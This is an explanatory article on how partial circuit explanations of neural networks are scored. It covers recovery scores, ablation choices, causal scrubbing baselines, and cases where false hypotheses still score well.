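# Scoring approximate circuit explanations of neural networks: loss recovered, logit difference, description length and proof bounds

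## What a score for a partial explanation measures

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm a trained neural network runs. Training produces that algorithm by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well, so researchers have to infer it from those numbers. On language models, much of this work takes the form of circuit explanations, in which a researcher claims that a small part of the network produces one narrow behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence. The claim almost always leaves something out, so the researcher also reports a number, usually a percentage, for how much of the behaviour that part accounts for. The meaning of that percentage depends on a few experimental decisions that rarely appear next to it.

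### Circuits, and why they leave a remainder

Any network can be treated as a computational graph, in which the nodes are steps of the calculation and the edges carry the result of one step to another. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the usual nodes are attention heads, which move information between word positions, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. Each head or block reads from a shared running total, called the residual stream, and adds its own result to it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes an edge as one component reading what an earlier one wrote. GPT-2 small, an old model that is still the field's standard test case, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

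A circuit is a subgraph of this graph that supposedly produces a given behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tests this by ablation: it runs the network on an input, overwrites the activation (the output value) of every attention head outside the circuit, and lets the rest of the network compute as usual. If the network still produces the behaviour, the circuit is enough to produce it, at least under that kind of ablation.

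The parts of a transformer do not correspond one-to-one with the jobs it does. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects evidence that one attention head can do several jobs and that one job can be spread across several heads. "Successor" heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and 1 into 2, also help to form acronyms, copy text and compare numbers. When He and colleagues trained a replacement for the attention layers that splits the layers' work into finer units, about 25% of the units spanned several of the original heads. A circuit that includes a head therefore also includes its unrelated work, and a circuit that omits a head with a small effect on the behaviour loses that effect. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that ablating one head disrupts several functions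 together, so the result shows that the head matters but not which function it matters for.

Dividing a network into different units changes which part goes unexplained, but some part always does. Whole layers are too coarse a unit, and single neurons respond to several unrelated things, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). The same review describes sparse dictionaries, small auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations as combinations of more readable units. When researchers inserted a dictionary of 16 million units into GPT-4, the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Some circuit studies add "error nodes" that contain everything the dictionary missed, which restores accuracy without explaining the missing part.

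### Four quantities to measure

A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a raw score called a logit. Suppose the vocabulary has only three words and the prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", an example of the task that Wang and colleagues call indirect object identification. The model gives "Mary" a logit of 3, "John" 1 and "the" 0. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials turns the logits into probabilities, here 84%, 11% and 4%. Adding 1 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

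The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer, here 3 − 1 = 2. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the right answer, here −ln 0.84 ≈ 0.17, and it would be 0 if the model were certain of "Mary". The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full model's probability distribution, P, with the circuit's, Q, by summing P ln(P/Q) over all words. It is 0 only if P and Q are identical.

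Now suppose that a circuit gets the two names right but has lost whatever kept "the" down.

| | Full model | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Logits for "Mary", "John", "the" | 3, 1, 0 | 3, 1, 3 |
| Probabilities | 84%, 11%, 4% | 47%, 6%, 47% |
| Logit difference | 2 | 2 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| KL divergence from the full model | 0 | 0.46 |

The logit difference does not change when a component raises the logits of both names equally, which can be an advantage. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference most among the common measures because this property separates which name the model predicts from whether it predicts a name at all. They also warn that it can rise merely because an intervention has lowered the logit of the wrong answer. KL divergence picks up every change in the output distribution, including many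 that the researcher may not care about.

The measures also differ in what they compare the circuit with. Loss and logit difference score the circuit against the correct answer, so it can score better than the network it is supposed to explain. KL divergence compares the circuit's output with the network's own, whether or not the network is correct. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced a widely used search algorithm for circuits, uses KL divergence.

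### What to put in place of an ablated component

Ablating a component means replacing its activation with another value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines the three standard replacements for a component whose activation on input x is A(x). Zero ablation replaces A(x) with 0, mean ablation with the average of A over a set of inputs, and resampling ablation with A(x′), the activation on another input x′.

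These three methods test different claims. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, possibly because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the usual average as a constant offset. Mean ablation keeps that offset, removing only what varies across the reference inputs (which name a head outputs) and keeping what they share (that the head outputs a name at all). A circuit found with zero ablation must therefore include the components that determine that a name should come next, whereas one found with mean ablation can leave them out.

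*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compares resampling with zero ablation on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so the true algorithm is not in dispute. At each position, the program reports the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resampling leaves that information unchanged, so the edge looks unnecessary, but zero ablation removes it and the edge looks essential. Earlier researchers had included the edge in the correct circuit and marked down three search methods, all based on resampling, for missing it. When Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit to match resampling and had all three methods work on edges, each method recovered the circuit perfectly.

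Mean and resampling ablation can also give different results. *Causal scrubbing*, Redwood Research's 2022 write-up of a procedure for testing interpretability hypotheses, gives a toy example. A model normally uses modules M1 and M2, but because modules were sometimes switched off at random during training, it learned to use M3 whenever M2 outputs zero. M2's mean is zero, so mean ablation triggers this fallback and M2 appears to do nothing. Replacing M2's activation with one from another input doesn't trigger the fallback, so the model uses the misleading activation and performance drops. Redwood prefers resampling for this reason, and because the mean of real activations may be a value that the network never produces.

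Resampling has its own drawback, though. Li and Janson distinguish damage from deletion, where the network loses information about the input, from damage from "spoofing", where the replacement gives it false or contradictory information. To estimate how much each contributes, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage. On the indirect object task, for the median component, that constant did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as zero ablation. The best constant reveals no more about the input than the other replacements do, so they attribute the rest of the damage, which is most of it for all three methods, to spoofing.

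The choice of x′ also affects which parts of the model the experiment locates. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest studying how a model completes "The Colosseum is in" by taking activations from "The Louvre is in", which changes the landmark and little else. Taking them from an Italian version of the sentence would instead locate the parts that track language.

### The recovery score

Most published percentages have the same form. Let m be the chosen measure, M the full network, C the circuit run with everything else ablated, and ∅ the "empty circuit" with every component ablated. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, define the score as

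$$R = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better on m than the empty circuit, whose value m(∅) is the baseline, and a score of 1 means that it matches the full network on m. R can also fall outside this range. For example, some heads make the correct answer less likely, and a circuit that omits them can score above 1. If m is the KL divergence, m(M) is zero and the formula reduces to 1 − m(C)/m(∅).

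The formula does not specify the behaviour that m measures, the inputs, the replacement values or the baseline. The choice of measure alone can determine whether a circuit scores well. If the empty circuit in the three-word example gives all the words equal logits, the circuit in the table recovers 100% of the logit difference, 37% of the loss and 19% by KL divergence, on the same prompt with the same ablation.

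The contrast between the original input and the input that supplies the replacement values defines the task. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the second input swaps a name for a random one, the circuit has to pick the right name over a random name, which is a different task from producing the right name. Miller and colleagues list further decisions about the ablation, such as whether to overwrite nodes or single edges and whether to do so at every word position. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure.

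The score also depends on the baseline. Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small. A hypothetical circuit that reaches 1.78 recovers half of that against a baseline of 0. But if the replacement values come from prompts where the other name is correct, the empty circuit may favour that name just as strongly, at −3.56, and the same circuit then recovers 75%.

The baseline can also remove more than the test of the circuit does. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) tests circuits made of MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards by mean-ablating the other neurons in those layers, leaving all attention heads and the earlier layers intact. Its baseline mean-ablates every head and every MLP neuron. A circuit with no neurons could therefore score above zero because of the components that the test left intact.

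### Trivial explanations and poor ones

Two explanations are available for any network without research, and a sound metric must give credit to neither. The first includes the whole network in the circuit. Nothing is ablated, so the recovery score R is exactly 1 for any measure or baseline. This explanation gets full credit because it is perfectly accurate, even though it simplifies nothing. The second claims that no part of the network is relevant to the behaviour. It is as simple as an explanation can be, but it correctly gets no credit, since R is 0 by construction when the baseline is the empty circuit.

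The usual remedy is to report size next to recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda consider 80% of performance from 1% of the components more impressive than 90% from 10%, which seems right, but they give no rule for trading one off against the other. Mueller and colleagues score a search method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to the whole graph, and take the area under the resulting curve. This works for ranking methods, but it doesn't show whether a particular circuit is a good explanation.

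Even a small, non-trivial explanation with a high score can be poor in at least three ways. First, it can be right on average but wrong on individual inputs. If the network's logit difference is 2 on each of two prompts and the circuit's is 4 on one and 0 on the other, both averages are 2 and R is 1. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found a similar case in GPT-2 small, where a circuit with a recovery score of 0.956 reproduced only 15.2% of the model's wrong answers.

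A partial explanation can give the right outputs from the wrong mechanism. Suppose that every test prompt names the recipient first, as the one about Mary and John does. The hypotheses "the network answers with the first name" and "the network answers with the name that appears only once" then both predict every correct answer. Outputs on those prompts can't distinguish the two, although the first hypothesis fails if the names are swapped. A related difficulty is that circuits with different edges can perform well on the same prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran the same search repeatedly on five small language models, varying only how common the words in the prompts were, and obtained 75 circuits. The circuits differed in their edges, but the edges specific to one group of prompts also worked on the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of circuit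 performance. They conclude that the circuits implement one computation. If so, a high score for any one of them is weak evidence that its particular list of edges is the mechanism.

Finally, an explanation can be true and leave the mechanism unexplained. Causal scrubbing allows a researcher to replace a function with any other that gives the same output on every input, so a lookup table of the network's answers is a legitimate restatement. The table contains no errors, but it doesn't explain how the network computes any of those answers. The causal scrubbing team openly accepts this, since they intended the procedure to check whether an interpretation is faithful to the network, not whether it is mechanistic.

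## Fraction of loss recovered and the choice of baseline

The fraction of loss recovered is the recovery score with average loss as its measure. Redwood Research used it to grade hypotheses in causal scrubbing. Each hypothesis must state what the important components compute, as well as which components matter, and the procedure then makes every activation swap that the hypothesis permits. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should stay the same. The score converts any rise in loss to a percentage, which depends heavily on the loss chosen as 0%.

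### From a hypothesis to a set of swaps

In *Causal scrubbing*, a hypothesis has three parts. The first is the network written as a computational graph G, with the loss calculation as its last step. The second is a simpler graph I, the interpretation, whose nodes compute things a person can understand. The third is a correspondence that matches every node of I to a node of G. Leaving a node of G unmatched amounts to claiming that it doesn't matter for the behaviour.

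Redwood's example is a network that reads three numbers, z₁, z₂ and z₃, and predicts a true-or-false label. Under the hypothesis, node A represents whether z₁ is above 3, node B whether z₂ is above 3, and node D whether at least one of z₁ and z₂ is above 3. Node C also feeds into D but has no counterpart in the hypothesis.

The correspondence implies only that inputs with the same answer are interchangeable at A, and doesn't specify how A encodes that answer. For example, z₁ is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so when the network runs on the first input, A's activation from the second should work just as well. C's activation can come from any input.

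Causal scrubbing makes all these swaps in the same run, working backwards from the output:

1. Draw a random input from the dataset. This is the reference input, and the loss will use its label.
2. Take each node that feeds the current one and has a match in I. Draw a new input on which the matched node of I has the same value as on the reference input. The new input becomes the reference for everything further upstream, where this procedure starts again.
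3. For the nodes that feed the current one but have no match, draw one random input and take all their activations from it.
4. Compute the current node from the activations collected in this way.
5. Repeat the whole process for many reference inputs and average the loss. The result is the scrubbed loss.

Suppose the reference input is (5, 6, 7). At least one of its first two numbers is above 3, so D can come from (8, 0, 4), which then becomes the reference for A and B. A must come from an input whose first number is above 3, such as (4, 1, 9), and B from one whose second number is at most 3, such as (2, 3, 5). Only the 4 matters within A and only the 3 within B, so the other two numbers in each come from a separate random input. C comes from a third random input, so the network computes its answer from pieces of five inputs, which need not include the original reference.

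Redwood had to make some decisions that an informal hypothesis leaves open, including whether all the unimportant nodes should get their activations from the same random input. The algorithm uses one random input for all the unimportant nodes that feed a given node, and a different one for those that feed another node. According to the appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, sampling a separate input for every unimportant node isn't well defined, because the same network can be represented with one node per layer or one per head. Sampling inputs separately for more nodes also makes the hypothesis stricter, because it permits more swaps.

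Another decision is to swap activations only between inputs that match exactly. If a component tracks a continuous quantity, the algorithm won't swap activations between two inputs whose values differ even slightly. Redwood's researchers call this inconsistent, since they accept hypotheses that preserve performance only roughly. The rule also makes some hypotheses impossible to test, because the dataset may contain no second input with the required property.

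The researcher may replace any function with an equivalent one, and so can also split a component's output into a predicted value and an error term, then treat the prediction as important and the error as noise. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier version of the same work, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call this freedom one of the biggest theoretical problems with the approach.

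### The shuffled-label baseline

To turn the scrubbed loss into a percentage, Redwood compares it with two others:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here L_model is the loss of the untouched network. L_shuffled is the loss after randomly shuffling the network's outputs across inputs, so that predictions are scored against the labels of other inputs. L_shuffled is higher than the loss of a calibrated predictor with no information about the input, because the shuffled predictions are as confident as before.

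This zero point was chosen because the goal was to explain why the model makes the guesses it makes, and someone with no idea why could only propose that its inputs and outputs are unrelated. Scrubbing under that hypothesis shuffles the outputs, so L_shuffled is the scrubbed loss of the empty explanation. It plays the same role as the empty circuit in the general recovery formula, except that here the network runs normally and only its final outputs are shuffled.

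The same appendix warns that the percentage is "not very meaningful as a fraction" and is mainly an aid for comparing losses. It also explains why Redwood compares average losses rather than the full range of outputs. Part of what a model does may be noise, and a hypothesis that had to match every output would have to explain the noise too. Even a randomly initialised network would then need an explanation. However, averaging means that improvements on some inputs can cancel damage on others, which *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* identifies as the main source of false positives.

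### Scores for a parenthesis classifier

Redwood's most detailed test used a three-layer transformer with two attention heads per layer. The model reads a string of up to 40 parentheses and classifies it as balanced, like "(())", or unbalanced, like "())(". On randomly generated strings, it is right 99.99% of the time and has a loss of 0.0003. Shuffling its outputs raises the loss to 4.30.

A string is balanced if it has as many opening as closing parentheses and if, reading from the right, the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones. From earlier work on the model, the team believed that it runs these two tests in separate heads. On this hypothesis, heads 1.0 and 2.0 (layer number, then head number, both counted from zero) output the result of the first test, and head 2.1 outputs whether the second test, on nesting depth, failed anywhere.

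The first hypothesis included only this much. To test it, the team replaced the outputs of heads 1.0 and 2.0 with their outputs on other strings that had the same count test result, and the output of head 2.1 with its output on a string that had the same depth test result. They took every other input to the final classification from a random string. The loss was 0.52, which is 88% recovered.

This hypothesis was slightly wrong because heads 1.0 and 2.0 also respond to whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis, so they treat ")(()" as unbalanced although its counts are equal. Adding this check to the hypothesis cut the loss to 0.30 and raised the fraction recovered to 93%. Most of the improvement was on balanced strings, where the loss fell from 1.31 to 0.65. The team noted that they would not have known from the first result alone that anything was missing, since 88% didn't look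 like a bad score.

The next hypotheses covered earlier parts of the network. In one, heads 1.0 and 2.0 get the count from head 0.0, which computes the proportion of opening parentheses from each position to the end of the string. This hypothesis scored 88%. As a control, the team also fed those two heads the output of head 0.0 on a random string. If the hypothesis was right, this should have destroyed the count, but the score was still 84%. Each point on this scale represents a loss of 0.043, more than a hundred times the model's entire loss, so even a four-point gap is a large difference in loss.

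Explaining head 2.1 was harder. The hypothesis was that this head detects a failure of the depth test at any position, which allows the algorithm to draw the input at each position from a different string. A single sign of failure among up to 40 strings is enough to make the head signal an unbalanced string. The scrubbed model therefore classified almost every string as unbalanced. Its loss on the balanced strings was 3.61, and the explanation recovered 77% of the loss overall. The score rose to 84% when the team corrected its account of head 0.0, which also attends somewhat to earlier positions.

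The most specific hypothesis combined the explanations of all three heads, and under it a single run can mix pieces of 51 different strings. Its loss was 1.22, close to the sum of the losses of its two halves, and its score was 72%.

### A constant guess scores 87%

About 26% of the strings in the dataset are balanced. A predictor that ignores its input and always gives "balanced" a probability of 26% has a loss of

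$$-(0.26 \ln 0.26 + 0.74 \ln 0.74) \approx 0.573$$

On Redwood's scale, that constant guess recovers 87% of the loss. The table also gives a second percentage for each hypothesis, on a scale where the constant guess scores 0%.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Accuracy | Recovered, from shuffled labels | Recovered, from constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Three heads, count and depth tests | 0.52 | 88% | 88% | 9% |
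| The same, with the check on the first parenthesis | 0.30 | 91% | 93% | 48% |
| Adding the source of the count | 0.55 | 87% | 88% | 4% |
| Adding the corrected depth test at each position instead | 0.68 | 88% | 84% | −19% |
| Adding both | 1.22 | 82% | 72% | −113% |
| Constant guess | 0.573 | 74% | 87% | 0% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 61% | 0% | −651% |

The hypotheses rank in the same order on both scales, because changing the zero point only stretches and shifts the scores, but their apparent quality is very different. The first hypothesis falls from 88% to 9%, and since the standard error of its loss is 0.04, it is barely distinguishable from a constant guess. The most specific hypothesis is far worse than a constant guess.

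The shuffled loss is high because the model is extremely confident. With 26% of the strings balanced, a shuffled output disagrees with the label about 38% of the time, so an average loss of 4.30 implies a loss of about 11 per disagreement. A loss that large means the output gave the correct label a probability of less than one in 50,000. A constant guess never makes such a confident mistake, so it gets a low loss without distinguishing any string from any other.

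After publication, Redwood's researchers pointed out that the 72% hypothesis does worse than a constant guess, and said they probably should have included the comparison. They still considered the hypothesis informative. They argued that scrubbing preserves the model's confidence, so a scrubbed model that is often right can still have a high loss because of a few very confident errors. They expected that rescaling its outputs to be less confident would give a much lower loss than the constant guess. A colleague replied that they shouldn't expect anyone else to care about scores worse than a constant guess without very extensive justification.

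The reported accuracy allows a rough check of this argument. The scrubbed model is right on 82% of strings, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right on 74%. Suppose someone keeps only the scrubbed model's yes-or-no answer and gives it a probability of 82% each time. The loss is then

$$-(0.82 \ln 0.82 + 0.18 \ln 0.18) \approx 0.47$$

which beats 0.573 and recovers 18% from the constant guess. So the authors are right that the hypothesis retains some of the model's knowledge about which strings are balanced. But 18% is a long way from 72%, even if a more careful rescaling might do better.

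The right zero point depends on the question. The shuffled baseline is suited to measuring how much of the model's link between input and output survives the swaps, and making a hypothesis more cautious can't lower that baseline. The constant guess shows whether the scrubbed model predicts labels better than someone who knows only their frequencies. A reader who sees "72% of loss recovered" will probably assume that the scrubbed model does better, which is false here. Reporting the losses beside the percentage would prevent that misunderstanding.

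### A different zero point for induction heads

Redwood's second test case was a language model with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLP blocks. Some heads in its second layer are induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. If "Dursley" has appeared earlier and the text now reads "Mrs. Durs", an induction head attends to the "ley" that followed the earlier "Durs" and predicts "ley" again.

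The team's *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* uses a different baseline from the parenthesis experiments. The researchers selected positions in web text where the current token (a word or piece of a word) was one for which induction often helps. The model's loss there was 0.160. When they replaced the induction heads' outputs with those from an unrelated text, the loss rose to 0.213. A loss of 0.213 counts as 0% recovered, so a hypothesis's percentage is the share of the 0.053 gap that it recovers.

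The narrower gap makes the test more demanding. Suppose that shuffling the correct next tokens would have raised the loss to 5, a figure chosen only for illustration. Against that baseline, disabling the induction heads would score 99%, and hypotheses about them would all score about the same. The 0.053 gap isolates the contribution of the heads that the researchers wanted to explain. Because the baselines differ, the 86% in this experiment is not comparable to the 88% in the parenthesis experiments.

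An attention head forms a query at the current position and compares it with a key at each earlier position to decide where to look. It then copies a value from there. In the textbook account of induction, the query and the value come directly from the tokens themselves, while the key comes from a first-layer head that records which token came just before. The team tested the three claims one at a time and then together:

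| Claim | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Values come only from the tokens themselves | 90% |
| Keys come only from the previous-token head | 79% |
| Queries come only from the tokens themselves | 51% |
| All three | 35% |

The low total did not surprise the team. Some of the researchers who had proposed the textbook account also guessed roughly the right range when the team described the experiment to them. An account can evidently be popular, and useful for recognising a type of head, while leaving out most of what the head uses.

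The team then revised the hypothesis in steps. First-layer heads often attend partly to the current token, which changes its representation in a predictable way. Including the average of this effect raised the score to 62%. Letting the queries and keys depend on the last three tokens raised it to 76%, which fits the idea that these heads respond more strongly when several tokens in a row match.

Three heads in the first layer attend to earlier copies of the current token. When Redwood left those heads and the previous-token head entirely untouched in the queries and keys, the score reached 91%. The final version no longer left the three heads untouched in the keys, and it claimed that in the queries they behave as if they attended only to the current token. It scored 86%. Redwood preferred this version because it explained more about what the heads do, although the percentage does not measure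 how specific a claim is.

### What the authors made of their percentages

A few months later, one of the authors commented under *Causal scrubbing* that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret the scores. "I don't really know what those numbers mean," the author wrote. A score of 95% would have inclined the author to think an explanation basically correct. At the scores they had, the author could only call the explanations partially correct, and there was no agreed way to measure partial correctness or weigh it against other virtues. The author thought the explanations might already be good enough for use in AI safety, or might be too incomplete to be worth anything.

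The author proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them. Someone with a good explanation might be able to construct inputs that fool the model, or to tell apart two mechanisms that the model uses for similar answers. Researchers could still search for explanations with high loss recovered, but they would judge success by performance on tasks like these. The author compared this to how developers train language models to predict text, then judge them largely on whether they write plausible text.

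Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the causal scrubbing work, was more critical in a later review. He still thought the metric was by far the most reasonable one available, and he took the results as evidence against the explanations. In his view, other researchers had little incentive to adopt causal scrubbing because it correctly makes their explanations look bad. The results helped convince the team to stop working on interpretability. He now doubts that anyone can produce very faithful explanations of models beyond toy examples, and instead recommends using practical tasks to test methods that rely on a model's internals. Another researcher replied that causal scrubbing had since worked reasonably well on small models, including networks trained to do modular arithmetic, where the existing explanation held up.

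These views are compatible because we can conclude from a low score that an explanation is missing something important without knowing how good a high score would be. The choice of baseline affects how we judge high scores more than low ones, since a baseline that is easier to beat raises every score between it and the full model.

### Splicing sparse autoencoders into a model

The same problem appears with sparse autoencoders, the usual form of sparse dictionary. To score one, researchers let the model run up to a chosen layer, replace the activation there with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and let the model continue. A common version of loss recovered puts its zero point at the loss after zero ablation of that activation:

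$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Setting an entire layer's activation to zero can leave the rest of the model with almost nothing usable, so L_zero can be very large. Almost any reconstruction then gets a high score. For example, if a model has a loss of 2.0, zero ablation raises it to 10 and splicing in the autoencoder raises it to 2.2, then the autoencoder recovers 97.5% of the loss.

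Whether an increase of 0.2 is small depends on how much training compute it would take to reverse it. Language models improve slowly with more compute. If, in this example, the loss falls by 0.2 for each tenfold increase in compute, the spliced model is only as good as one trained with a tenth of the original compute. An autoencoder that raised the loss to 2.4 would still recover 95% of the loss, but the spliced model would be only as good as one trained with a hundredth of the compute.

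Splicing OpenAI's 2024 autoencoder into GPT-4 raised the model's loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. This measure, compute-equivalent loss, has no arbitrary zero point, and a reader can judge it without knowing how badly the model performs with a layer removed. It requires a curve of loss against training compute, which exists for general text but rarely for a narrow task such as completing a name. Two models with the same average loss can also fail at different things, so the spliced GPT-4 may have different abilities from a smaller GPT-4 with the same loss.

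A less damaging replacement value than zero would also make a high percentage harder to reach. Li and Janson found that, on the indirect object task, the least damaging constant raises the loss only 11% as much as zero does. If the same ratio held in the example, the loss that scores 0% would drop from 10 to 2.88, and the autoencoder that raises the loss to 2.2 would recover 77% instead of 97.5%.

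More recent circuit evaluations, including the 2025 benchmark MIB and the 2026 study of arithmetic neurons, keep the recovery formula but set its zero point by ablating components. This avoids the shuffled-label baseline, but the score still depends on how much damage the ablation does. Zhang and colleagues counted how many of the model's wrong answers a circuit reproduces, which requires no loss baseline.

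Researchers have also tried the kind of practical test that the Redwood author proposed, using circuits built from sparse units. A person looked through the units in a classifier's circuit and picked out those unrelated to the intended task. The classifier generalised better after the researchers ablated these units.

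## Wrong explanations that recover all of the loss

A score of 100% means that the swaps a hypothesis permits left the average loss unchanged. This should happen if the hypothesis is true, but it can also happen if it is false. Changing the baseline doesn't help, because a scrubbed loss equal to the model's own loss scores 100% whatever loss counts as 0%. In a comment under *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, one of the causal scrubbing authors regretted having called the method a test of hypotheses. The author preferred to say that it works out one strong prediction of a hypothesis, which can be true even if the hypothesis is false.

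Jérémy Scheurer, David Lindner and three co-authors wrote that post in 2023 to find out when this happens. They built small computational graphs by hand, so they knew how each one worked and could check the scores against that. They make no claim about how often the same failures occur in trained networks.

### Twenty-four ways to add four digits

The score works well on Scheurer and colleagues' first graph, which adds four random digits from left to right, as ((x₀ + x₁) + x₂) + x₃. They wrote 24 hypotheses about it, one for each order in which a graph could add the digits. Every order gives the same total, but the partial sums differ.

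The input [4, 9, 6, 1] adds up to 20, and the graph's first step computes 4 + 9 = 13. Under the hypothesis that the graph works in reverse order, that step would hold 1 + 6 = 7, so causal scrubbing can take its value from any input whose last two digits add up to 7, such as [2, 3, 5, 2]. But on that input the step holds 2 + 3 = 5. If nothing else changes, the output is 5 + 6 + 1 = 12 instead of 20.

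The correct order had a scrubbed loss (mean squared error) of 0, compared with 68.2 for random labels. Swapping the first two digits didn't change the loss, because x₀ + x₁ and x₁ + x₀ are the same partial sum. Other changes to the order raised the loss, which increased with the number of incorrect partial sums.

### Cancellation

The next graph is supposed to compute XOR, which is 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match, but it returns the first bit. The false hypothesis is that it returns the second bit. Causal scrubbing can therefore replace any input with another that has the same second bit, which makes the first bit random, and so the output too.

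| Input | Correct answer | Model's output | Model's error | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Scrubbing makes the model worse on the two inputs it got right and better on the two it got wrong, so the average error doesn't change. Scheurer and colleagues call this cancellation. They measured an error of 0.51 after scrubbing, attribute the difference from 0.5 to sampling noise, and count the result as 100% recovered. The percentage is strictly undefined here, because random labels also give an error of 0.5 and the formula divides zero by zero.

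Their second example avoids this problem because the model does much better than chance. It adds up a list of numbers, of which the last is always +1 or −1 and the others are random digits, but its answer is always 2 too high. The false hypothesis is that the last number doesn't matter. Scrubbing replaces that number with a random one, which changes it half the time:

| Last number | Model's error | Error after scrubbing | Average after scrubbing |
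|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2 | 2 if unchanged, 0 if changed | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 2 if unchanged, 4 if changed | 3 |

The average error is 2.0 before and after scrubbing, against 6.0 for random labels, so a false hypothesis recovers exactly 100% of the loss.

The balance is exact only because this test uses absolute error, so a rise from 2 to 4 offsets a fall from 2 to 0. Squared error penalises large mistakes more heavily, so scrubbing would raise the loss from 4 to 6. The hypothesis would still recover about 96% of the loss, since the last number contributes little to the total.

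### Why cancellation needs a model that makes errors

The swaps can cancel an increase in loss on some inputs only by reducing the loss on others. Losses of this kind can't be negative, so the swaps can reduce the loss on any input by at most the model's original loss there. Averaged over the dataset, the reductions can't exceed the model's own loss, and neither can the increases they cancel.

This gives a quick check on real results. Redwood's parenthesis classifier has a loss of 0.0003, so cancellation can have hidden almost nothing in its scores. It could have hidden more in the induction experiment, where the model's loss was 0.160, three times the gap of 0.053 between a score of 0% and one of 100%. Some of that loss comes from text that no model could predict, where swaps can't systematically lower the loss. This leaves less room for cancellation, but we can't tell how much less from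 the model's loss alone.

A false hypothesis can even make the model look better than it is. In an appendix example from *Causal scrubbing*, a model is asked for the last bit of a number's hash, a scrambled version of the number that the model can't compute. In easy mode, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard mode, a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" scores 0 in both. The model therefore guesses in easy mode and answers "I don't know" in hard mode, averaging 0.25 points if the modes are equally common.

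The false hypothesis is that the model gives its guess in easy mode and the correct answer in hard mode. Suppose the correct answer to a hard question is 1. Half the permitted replacements are other hard questions, on which the model answers "I don't know". The rest are easy questions on which it happens to guess 1. So the scrubbed model answers half the hard questions, always correctly, and averages 5 points on them. It does slightly worse in easy mode, but its overall average rises to about 2.6. The model never learned to compute the hash, so the correct answers come from the hypothesis, which determines the replacements.

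Redwood also describes less contrived ways to overestimate a model. Some components suppress a rule that is useful on some inputs but doesn't apply to others, and where the rule does apply, they only hurt performance. A hypothesis that omits both these and some helpful components may match the model's loss. Scrubbing can also reduce random errors. If two error terms are always equal, sampling them independently halves the variance of their sum.

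Causal scrubbing is still a hard test to pass. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that even one of causal scrubbing's two conditions was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, and that the paper's circuits are not fully faithful by the causal scrubbing standard.

### Two algorithms with the same outputs

Two functions are extensionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input. Quicksort and mergesort, for example, both sort a list but use different steps. If a single node of a hypothesis stands for "sorts the list", causal scrubbing can't show which algorithm the network uses there.

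Scheurer and colleagues demonstrated this with a graph that checks whether 1/x₀ < 1/x₁, for digits from 1 to 9. Their hypothesis was that the graph checks whether x₀ > x₁. The scrubbed error was 0, compared with 0.49 for random labels. The hypothesis is right about the outputs for these digits, but a reader could easily conclude that the graph compares the digits directly, when it computes two reciprocals first. This matters outside the test data. For x₀ = −1 and x₁ = 2, the graph outputs true but the hypothesis predicts false.

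A reader replied that the method can distinguish quicksort from mergesort if the hypothesis is more detailed. Dividing quicksort into several nodes specifies particular intermediate results, so scrubbing a network that uses mergesort would damage its performance. The digit-adding experiment supports this reply, since all 24 orders give the same total and differ only in their partial sums. Another reader thought that carefully tracking which nodes a claim covers would solve the problem. The post's authors agreed, but had found this easy to overlook when one algorithm seems obvious.

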